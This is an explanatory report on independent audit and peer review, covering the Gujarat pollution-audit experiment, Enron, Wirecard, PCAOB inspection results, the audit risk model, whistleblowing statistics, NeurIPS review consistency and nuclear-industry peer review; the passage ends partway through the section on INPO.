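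The old system already limited how long an auditor could work for a plant, and auditors who lied could be decertified. But the regulator gave most audit reports only a formal review, so it had no regular way of catching them. In the formula, *b* was close to zero, so a severe penalty deterred almost nobody.

The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. About 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly just for that day. Even an honest auditor would then have recorded a misleadingly clean result. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

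Gujarat changed its rules in January 2015 to require random assignment of auditors and double-checking, according to 3ie, the non-profit that supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that plants now pay a fixed amount and that software assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. In the experiment, the researchers raised the money instead. The difference may not matter much, since a plant that can neither choose its auditor nor negotiate the fee has little to bargain with.

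The national rules that India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August are less clear. One rule requires random assignment of auditors to projects, but another lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks. The ministry left fees to later guidelines. If companies can still commission their own audits and negotiate the price, much of the conflict of interest that the Gujarat reform removed could return.

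### Evidence from accounting, credit ratings and supply chains

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it controlled. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from it in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other work. Early in 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and the firm took him off Enron matters after Enron complained.

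Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron as a client. But the partner in charge of the audit worked almost entirely on Enron. Reputation protects the public only if the people who stand to lose it also control the audit. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had stopped auditing.

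The case does not prove that consulting fees corrupt audits. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. Congress still barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors and made the lead partner step down from the audit after five years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had asked for compulsory rotation of audit firms as well, but Congress left that out, and companies still pay their auditors. The European Union later required most listed companies to change firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases.

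Credit rating agencies also earn most of their income from the companies whose debt they rate. A company could show a planned bond to several agencies and pay only the one it chose, so in practice the fee depended on a good rating. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for their preliminary work too. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the problem. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency that assessed the same bundles of debt, and found that the surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake, which a general difference in method would not easily explain.

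International brands send auditors to their suppliers to look for child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. Nobody assigned payment or auditors at random, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways. Still, the results on training and team membership show that independence isn't enough, because an auditor under no pressure can also fail to notice violations.

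The findings also show that auditors with more general auditing experience reported more violations, while those who had previous contact with the particular factory reported fewer. Defenders of long relationships tend to combine these two kinds of experience. An overseer who accepts these findings would send an experienced auditor who has never been to that factory.

### Inspecting the auditors

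The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed American companies. It inspects firms with 100 or more such clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

PCAOB inspectors read parts of the auditor's file, question the audit team and judge whether the work supports the conclusion, whereas the engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution again. The inspectors report a "Part I.A deficiency" if they believe the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence about the accounts or the company's internal controls over financial reporting.

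A deficient audit can therefore accompany accurate accounts. If an auditor never tested how a company valued its stock, the valuation may still be right. The inspectors usually cannot tell, because they have the auditor's records and the company's public statements but no direct access to its books or managers. In PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), eight of 64 audits had such deficiencies, but the inspection did not lead to a finding that the auditor's opinion was wrong in any of the eight. An audit may also pass inspection although the accounts are false, since inspectors review only part of each file and a careful auditor can still miss a fraud.

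The published rates have fallen sharply. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
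| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The combined deficiency rate for the "Big Four" firms was 8% in 2025. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports deficiencies in 39% of the audits inspected across all firms in 2024. Brokerage audits are inspected under a separate programme and do worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of those they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

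Inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky, so these rates do not describe audits in general. At KPMG they chose 12 of the 64 at random, and all eight deficient audits came from the other 52. By the sampling formula, finding no deficiencies in 12 random audits supports only the claim that fewer than about 22% of the firm's audits are deficient, assuming inspectors miss nothing.

George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, doubts that the latest improvement is real. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he calculates that if the trend since 2022 had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been 17%. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The four firms' reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had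 the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed. He acknowledges that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process confidential.

The firms have another explanation. EY, for example, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Big Four's deficiency rate had also been as low as 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so 8% is less unusual than the comparison with 2023 suggests. In October 2026 the board's staff reported improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). But a more lenient inspector would also find fewer deficiencies everywhere. Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would show whether anyone had removed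 findings. The public cannot see the drafts, but Kramer points out that the directors who hire these firms can ask for them.

Later rates may be even harder to compare. On 2 November 2026 the SEC approved changes to the rule on audit firms' quality control. Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, calls that rule the foundation of the board's plan to look less at individual audits and more at the firms' own control systems. A good system should prevent bad audits, but inspectors can confirm this only by continuing to examine a fair number of individual audits.

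### The case for letting the client pay

Defenders of client-paid audit point out that a large company's books take a long time to learn, and that a new auditor may not know where the difficult judgements lie. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraudulent accounts were more common in an auditor's first three years with a company and no more common after a long relationship. Troubled companies may change auditors more often, which would explain part of this. The supply-chain results suggest the opposite, but a factory visit takes days and depends less on knowing the factory's history. Duflo and colleagues themselves suggest that an outside body should assign financial auditors for longer than a year. Changing the individuals while keeping the firm, as American law does with lead partners, also preserves some of the knowledge.

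Concern for reputation is more likely to keep auditors honest in financial audits than in pollution audits. A company that wants to borrow cheaply needs investors to believe its accounts, so it has a reason to pay for an auditor they trust. A plant in Gujarat had to satisfy only a regulator that hardly used the reports, so it could buy the cheapest report the regulator would accept. Even there, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more. In financial audits, though, the companies with the most to hide gain the most from a lenient auditor, and those are the companies investors most need audits to expose.

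Liability, like any other penalty, works only if the auditor can pay. Enron's investors recovered about $7 billion, nearly all of it from banks, because Enron's auditor, Andersen, had little left. Lawsuits also often come years after the failure, when the partner who signed the accounts may have retired.

The evidence is strongest against letting the client choose the auditor and negotiate the fee when nobody repeats any of the work. The evidence against client payment itself is weaker. An overseer with a small budget can appoint the auditor, charge the client a fixed fee and spend its own money on back-checks, which repeat some of the auditor's work. In financial audit, the appointment would have to last several years, and the back-checkers would need access to the company's books, which PCAOB inspectors do not have.

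## Carrying out an audit

Financial audit has the most settled method for finding problems, and other kinds of audit borrow much of it. No auditor can check every transaction at a large company, so much of the work is deciding which claims in the accounts could be seriously wrong and what evidence would show it.

### From scope to opinion

In a financial audit, the auditor and the company first agree on the scope, which is the businesses and the year the audit covers, and the criteria, which are the accounting rules the accounts must follow. An auditor may never examine a subsidiary outside the scope. At Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, a partner's disputed revenue allegedly passed through subsidiaries in Dubai and Dublin that the group's auditor did not audit. The allegation comes from press reports summarised in KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special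 Investigation* (2020).

The auditor then breaks the accounts down into the claims management is making. If the manufacturer lists €8 million of stock, its managers are claiming that the stock exists, that the company owns it, that the list is complete and that the value is right. Each claim needs its own test. To check that stock exists, the auditor picks items from the list and looks for them in the warehouse. Checking that the list is complete requires the reverse, starting with items in the warehouse. This second test alone would never expose invented stock, because the auditor would pick only items that exist.

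A misstatement is material if it could change a reasonable investor's decision. Auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, here €1 million. They plan their tests around a lower figure, perhaps €700,000, because several smaller errors can add up to more than €1 million. A much smaller error may also be material if it turns a loss into a profit or conceals a bribe.

Auditors next assess risk so that they can focus their work where a material error is most likely. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 12* tells auditors of listed American companies to study the business and its environment, its internal controls, and whatever they learned when they took on the client. The sources of risk it mentions include accounting staff who lack the necessary skills and computer systems that record transactions wrongly.

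Controls are the company's own safeguards, such as a rule that nobody pays an invoice until a second person has matched it to an order and a delivery note. The auditor follows one payment from start to finish to see whether the rule would catch a mistake, then examines payments from across the year to see whether staff applied it. If they did, the auditor can test fewer of the underlying items.

Auditors call the tests of those items substantive procedures. They count stock, recalculate interest, match sales to deliveries and ask why a profit margin has jumped. They also write to ask banks what they hold for the company and customers what they owe it. These confirmations are valuable because they bypass the company. The international standard, ISA 505, therefore requires the auditor to control the requests, including the choice of whom to ask. Letting the client post the letter or collect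 the answer removes most of the benefit.

At the end, the auditor adds up the errors, asks management to correct them and compares what remains with the materiality threshold. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. A qualified opinion means they are fairly presented except for a particular item, and an adverse opinion means the accounts as a whole are not. If the auditor could not get enough evidence, it can decline to give an opinion. It also reports weak controls to the directors and checks the following year whether they have been fixed.

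### How much testing is enough

Auditors use the audit risk model to decide how much to test:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. It has three factors. Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises, leaving controls aside. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, from a state accountants' society, notes that a recent American standard kept this structure, treating inherent and control risk together as the "risk of material misstatement".

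The auditor can influence only the last factor, so it works backwards from a target. Suppose it will accept an audit risk of 5%, assumes the worst about inherent risk (100%) and judges that the controls would miss half of all material misstatements:

detection risk = 5% / (100% × 50%) = 10%

The tests must therefore have no more than a 10% chance of missing a material misstatement. The table shows how this limit affects the workload. It uses the sampling formula for clean results and assumes that a material misstatement would make 5% of the items wrong.

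| Inherent risk | Control risk | Permitted detection risk | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 100% | 50% | 10% | 45 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 32 |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 14 |

PCAOB's *AS 1101* describes the same relationship without numbers. The higher the assessed risk, the more evidence the auditor must get from substantive tests. It adds that auditors lower detection risk by choosing the nature and timing of their tests as well as the amount. One reply directly from a bank may be stronger evidence than a hundred copies of bank statements supplied by the client.

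The percentages look more precise than they are. Nobody has records from thousands of similar companies to show that control risk is 50%. An auditor who finds 25 payments properly approved has learned something about the clerks, but very little about whether the finance director could bypass them. Many firms just rate each risk as high, medium or low. The auditor's judgement of risk also affects the cost of the audit, since moving from the first row of the table to the last cuts the sample by three quarters.

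Multiplying the factors is also valid only if each one measures the chance of failure given that the earlier safeguards have already failed. When a clerk makes a typing error, the failure of the controls may not make the auditor's tests any less likely to find it. But a finance director who can override the controls can often forge the documents the auditor will ask for, so detection risk is highest in the cases where the controls have failed. An auditor who estimates detection risk from experience with honest mistakes will do too little to find fraud.

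The 5% is the share of all sets of accounts that are wrong but pass the tests. As with the confidence level of a sample, it is not the chance that accounts which passed are wrong. In the worked example, 50 of every 100 sets would contain a material misstatement after the controls had been applied. Auditors would find 45 of these and miss five. The 50 correct sets would also pass, so five of the 55 sets that passed, or 9%, would be wrong.

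### Auditing safety and management systems

A factory safety audit follows much the same order, but most of the evidence is what people do and the records they leave.

| Step | Financial audit | Safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and criteria | A group's accounts for one year; accounting rules | A site or process; the law, a permit or a standard such as ISO 45001 |
| Management's claims | Assets exist, debts are complete, values are right | Managers have identified the hazards, safeguards work, staff are trained |
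| Materiality | Mainly a sum of money | How badly a failure could hurt someone, and how likely it is |
| Tests | Documents, recalculation, stock counts | Watching work, interviewing staff on every shift, trying the equipment |
| Outside confirmation | Banks, customers, lawyers | Contractors, equipment makers, insurers' injury claims |
| Result | An opinion on the accounts as a whole | A list of failures, graded by seriousness |
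| Follow-up | Corrected accounts, repaired controls | A return visit to see whether the repair works |

Suppose a factory requires mechanics to cut the power to a press and lock the switch before they reach inside. After reading the rule, an auditor can check whether mechanics follow it by comparing the maintenance log with the signed lock-out forms. If the log shows 40 repairs and there are only 31 forms, nine repairs need explaining. But mechanics can sign a form without fitting the lock, so the auditor should also watch a repair, preferably on a night shift, and talk to the mechanics without their manager present.

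A rule that everyone follows may still fail. The mechanics may be locking a switch that no longer controls the press because somebody rewired it. An auditor could discover this by pressing the start button with the lock on and everyone clear, but not by reading documents. Financial auditors similarly distinguish between the design of a control and how it operates, and PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 8* makes control risk depend on both.

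Materiality is stricter in safety audits than in financial ones. An overstatement in one account may partly cancel an understatement in another, but an extra guard on one press doesn't protect the person working at the next. A sample that supports the claim that under 5% of guards are missing may be good enough when the hazard is tripping. The auditor should check every safeguard whose failure could kill someone.

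### Reasonable assurance and the expectation gap

A financial auditor promises "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material misstatement. This means a high level of confidence but no guarantee, because auditors work from samples, rely on estimates and may be deceived by skilled forgers. An auditor may correctly approve the accounts of a company that is about to fail, if the accounts disclose how bad its financial position is.

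The public tends to expect more of an audit than it provides, a difference accountants call the expectation gap. In 2005 the head of one of the four largest accounting firms complained that investors take an audit as assurance of a company's financial health, when it only attests to the accuracy of the financial statements, "based on information that the company itself provides".

His description understates the auditor's duty to detect fraud. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the SEC reminds auditors that their duty covers material misstatements "whether caused by error or fraud". It warns them against focusing on the risk of error and overlooking signs of fraud, and asks them to consider how managers could commit and conceal fraud. So when an audit misses a fraud, only an examination of the audit work can show whether the public expected too much or the auditor did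 less than the standards require.

### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard said that partner companies processed card payments for it in countries where it had no licence. The money it earned supposedly went into escrow accounts that a trustee held for it at OCBC Bank in Singapore. EY, its auditor, had to test whether this cash existed.

In March 2016, EY received a true answer from the outside trustee it had asked about Wirecard's cash, but let Wirecard explain it away. The trustee's director told EY in writing that his firm had held no money for Wirecard at the end of 2015, when the accounts showed about €150 million. According to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), EY asked Wirecard to clarify. Wirecard's head of accounting replied that the trustee meant only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would follow. It reached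 Wirecard the same day, and the trustee then confirmed the money to EY as well. A senior employee in Wirecard's finance department later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant.

From 2016 to 2018, EY did not ask OCBC whether it held the money, according to people with first-hand knowledge cited in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. Instead, EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee. Oliver Bellenhaus, a Wirecard executive and the chief witness at the Munich trial, testified that he had forged bank statements and balance confirmations, which the trustee passed on to EY. Fortune (2020) reports that OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there.

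EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee. Those laws might have led OCBC to refuse an unauthorised request, but an account holder can normally permit its bank to reply. EY could have asked the trustee for that permission and written to the bank at an address it had found independently. If the trustee had refused, EY could have treated the balance as unproven and qualified its opinion.

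Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019 to investigate press allegations. By late April 2020 KPMG still had no escrow account statements or bank confirmations covering 2016 to 2018. Most of the documents it received were electronic copies that it could not authenticate. By then Wirecard said the money had moved to the Philippines, and KPMG saw letters from two banks confirming balances for the end of 2019. KPMG would not rely on the letters until the department that handles such inquiries at each bank had confirmed the balances directly. The pandemic delayed those confirmations.

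Evidence that money had arrived would not have been enough either. Wirecard received €50 million in 2018, purportedly from an escrow account. The head of accounting later admitted forging documents when KPMG asked for the payment authorisation, though he denied any part in the wider fraud (The Irish Times, *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents*, 2022). An auditor would have had to trace the payment to the account that sent it and find out who owned that account.

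Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) maintained that the company's partner revenues for those years were verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts", and cited balance confirmations from the partners and trustees. KPMG had explained that a forensic investigation sometimes demands stronger evidence than an audit and traces transactions to their origin. But an auditor can ask a bank for a balance without a forensic investigation. On 22 June 2020 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion was missing.

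The criminal case was still open in late 2026. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, says the partner business was real and others diverted its profits without his knowledge. In September the presiding judge said the court had found no indication that the business existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives 14 January as the verdict date for Braun and two co-defendants.

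### Who uncovers fraud

External auditors find only a small share of known frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied American companies with assets of more than $750 million. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and excluded those that involved smaller companies, were dismissed or settled for low amounts, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to identify who first brought it to light. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called its whistleblower.

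In 152 of the cases, the exposure came from outside the company's own governance. Of these, employees exposed 17%, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 7%. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by fines and settlements, the auditors' share fell to 7% and the journalists' rose to 24%.

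The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about fraud that people commit against their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13% and external audits about 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Frauds that external auditors found had typically lasted 18 months, compared with 12 months for those exposed by tips.

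Neither study shows that audits are nearly useless. Both leave out frauds that nobody found and frauds that nobody attempted because an auditor was coming. Dyck and colleagues also miss frauds stopped before they became public, such as when an auditor makes a company correct its accounts before publishing them. Their cases are allegations, since the companies settled before any verdict.

The ACFE figures have other biases. The association asked each member to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. Most respondents investigate fraud for their own employer, and only 2% are external auditors. The cases are mostly thefts, with a median loss of $104,000, and just 6% involved false financial statements. At the invented manufacturer, a theft of that size would be about a tenth of the materiality threshold, so the auditor would not design tests to find it. The American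 study, which covers large listed companies, is a fairer test, but auditors still exposed only about one case in ten.

Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds detected by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when a new American standard, SAS 99, gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. The standard may not explain the whole increase, because auditors had also just watched Arthur Andersen collapse.

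### Why audits need reports from insiders

Employees come across fraud during ordinary work, whereas an auditor has to look for it in a sample of documents that the company supplies. A warehouse worker, for example, can see that a lorry is empty without testing anything. But speaking up can harm their careers. Of the employees named in the American cases, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed unnamed. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of those who audited a fraudulent company and did not expose it.

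A reporting channel should therefore allow anonymity and bypass the managers who may be accused, for example by going to independent directors or an outside body. Wirecard had an internal whistleblowing system, but when KPMG asked for every relevant report received during its investigation, it eventually heard that there had been none. Over the same months, outsiders sent information directly to KPMG, some of them anonymously, and whistleblowers had already been talking to the *Financial Times*. People were evidently willing to report what they knew, but apparently not through a channel the company ran.

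In the ACFE survey, organisations with a formal reporting channel had a median loss of $100,000 and detected fraud after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. The comparison probably exaggerates the channel's effect, because organisations that set one up tend to have other good controls.

Legal protection for whistleblowers may achieve little on its own. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act increased the share of frauds exposed by employees. Financial rewards seem to work better. Under American law, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. In health care, where such claims are common, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may also attract weak or malicious claims, but the ACFE survey cannot show how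 many, because it includes only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible.

Auditors can use tips to decide where to test, but they still need to check them. If someone reports that a warehouse is empty, an auditor can visit it and count the stock. Auditors therefore need to see the original reports, including those that managers have dismissed, before choosing what to test.

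## Running a peer review

A peer reviewer comes from outside, as an auditor does, but has experience of the work being reviewed. In a nuclear plant's control room, an auditor can check that the operators followed the written procedure. An operator from another plant may also notice that the crew was slow to believe an alarm, or that other plants stopped using the procedure years ago.

This closeness has drawbacks. People with the same training often share mistaken assumptions, so a whole team of peers may overlook something a stranger would ask about. Peers may be rivals. A scientist can hold up a competitor's paper, and AI companies that test each other's models compete for the same customers. Peers may also be too lenient, because the people they review today may review them next year.

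### How a conference reviews a paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received 9,122 papers in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the conference chose among them. Journals follow similar steps, usually with an editor in charge and sometimes with several rounds of revision.

The conference first assigns each paper to an area chair, a researcher who recommends reviewers for a batch of papers and oversees the reviews. In 2021 there were 708 area chairs and more than 8,000 reviewers, all unpaid. Nearly every paper got at least three reviews. The choice of reviewers influences the result, since one expert may admire a method that another finds unpromising.

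NeurIPS review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. This is meant to stop reviewers from favouring famous authors and to let junior researchers criticise senior ones safely. But reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper. In medical journals, attempts to hide the authors' identity worked in only about half to two thirds of cases. One early study found that hiding it improved the reviews, but three larger ones found no improvement.

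Reviewers assess the paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance in writing, and score it from 1 to 10, where 6 means slightly above the acceptance threshold. They also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Under the form's definitions, only a 5 implies that the reviewer checked the mathematics carefully, and a reviewer who did not can still choose 3, "fairly confident".

The authors then had a week to reply, after which the reviewers discussed the paper and could change their scores. The area chair recommended a decision and explained it to the authors. Senior area chairs compared area chairs' decisions to keep the standard consistent across batches of papers, and helped the programme chairs settle difficult cases. Four months after the deadline, the conference had accepted 25.6% of the papers.

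None of these steps requires anyone to look at the raw data or at how the researchers behaved. In an essay reposted as CrossFit's *Peer Review*, Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, calls a review that asks for the data and repeats the analyses "vanishingly rare". A reviewer of a drug trial typically sees averages and cannot tell whether the patients existed. NeurIPS asks authors to complete a checklist covering topics such as reproducibility and ethics, but they fill it in themselves, so it doesn't give reviewers the independent evidence that a financial auditor gets by writing to the bank.

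### How often reviewers agree

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested whether a second committee would make the same decisions. They chose about 10% of the submissions at random, split the reviewers into two groups and had each group review those papers independently. Cortes and Lawrence reanalysed the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and her fellow chairs repeated the experiment in 2021 with more papers. The reviewers did not know that a second committee was reading the same paper.

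| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement, as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees disagreed on only about a quarter of the papers, yet each rejected about half of what the other accepted. The second figure is higher because it leaves out the papers that both committees rejected, which were the majority. In 2021 the two committees made 401 acceptances, counting a paper twice if both accepted it, and in 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper. If decisions had been random, the other committee would have rejected the paper in 77% of cases.

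The 2021 figures have two weaknesses. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after reading the reviews. Excluding these raises the disagreement rate to 26.6%, though both committees would probably have rejected many of them. Some authors also put more effort into responding to the committee that seemed more favourable, which may have made the committees disagree more.

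NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments in which separate committees reviewed the same papers, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become less consistent. Accepting a smaller share of papers would make decisions more arbitrary. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for the more prestigious presentation slots and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three.

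Most of the disagreement seems to have been about merit. The organisers asked the chairs who had handled disputed papers to compare the two sets of reviews. In 48% of the answers, the chairs called the paper borderline. In 45% they preferred their own committee's decision, and in 7% the other committee's. But in some cases one committee had found a faulty proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Four papers accepted by one committee had a fatal flaw, and the organisers rejected them.

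Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a score is personal opinion. They split the score *y* that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* into three parts:

y(i, j) = f(i) + b(j) + e(i, j)

Here *f* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *e* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The variances of *f*, *b* and *e* were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the organisers have corrected for generosity, the quality that all reviewers see accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation in scores.

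Averaging several reviewers' scores should cancel out some of their personal opinion. Under this model, the average scores of two three-person committees would have a correlation of about 0.75 if the reviewers' opinions were independent, but the observed correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may influence one another during discussion, in which case a third reviewer adds less information than an independent one would.

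Greater agreement would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers for their long reference lists would agree with each other and still be wrong. So they compared the scores with each paper's citations seven years later. Scores did not correlate significantly with citations for accepted papers, but rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere had more citations if they had scored higher. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones. However, citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

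### How many mistakes reviewers find

The NeurIPS duplicate experiment cannot show how many mistakes reviewers miss, because two committees that overlook the same mistake still agree. To measure that, researchers have to know where the mistakes are, so some medical journals have deliberately inserted mistakes into papers before sending them to reviewers.

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports did not change how many weaknesses they found. The same year William Baxt and colleagues reported a similar test at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose reviewers missed two thirds of the ten major errors.

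Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 *BMJ* reviewers on three papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them between papers made little difference.

The detection rate for a major error is therefore roughly 30% per reviewer. If three reviewers worked independently and every error were equally hard to find, at least one of them would notice it with probability

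1 − (1 − 0.30)³ = 0.66

In practice, some errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose that 60% of reviewers in a field would notice one error and none would notice another. The average detection rate is still 30%, but three reviewers working independently would find only 47% of such errors on average, and a fourth from the same field would also miss the second. The remedy for this shared blind spot is a reviewer with different training, such as a statistician.

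These experiments may make reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest, since the editor can reject the paper for that flaw alone. But this does not explain why about 7% of the *Annals* reviewers recommended accepting a paper with ten major errors.

Later research has mostly examined missing information, such as a trial report that does not explain how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of these omissions in a set of randomised trials. A checklist seems to help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a trial took a short online course, then each assessed one manuscript using a nine-point checklist. On average,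 they judged 6.4 of the nine points correctly, compared with 5.0 for the journals' usual review. Tossing a coin for each point would give 4.5. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the checklist, because the usual reviewers may not have set out to cover those nine points.

General training has a weaker record. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback did not clearly improve the quality of their reports, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

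An editor should treat disputes about merit and missed mistakes as separate problems. More reviewers can make decisions about merit less arbitrary, but according to Beygelzimer and colleagues, accepting more papers may not help much. Finding mistakes takes a checklist, a specialist or access to the data. An editor can measure what share of errors reviewers catch by occasionally planting some, much as the Gujarat researchers used back-checks to test auditors. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a teaching trial for junior doctors that used five published papers with ten planted errors in each.

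### How nuclear operators review each other

Peer review between organisations can go further than reading a paper, because the reviewers can visit. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission said that obeying the regulations was not enough and that the industry should police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it.

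INPO explains its methods in a chapter of *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating between a full peer review and a smaller check. A full review team has traditionally had 18 to 25 members. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025, in addition to about 375 permanent and longer-term staff.

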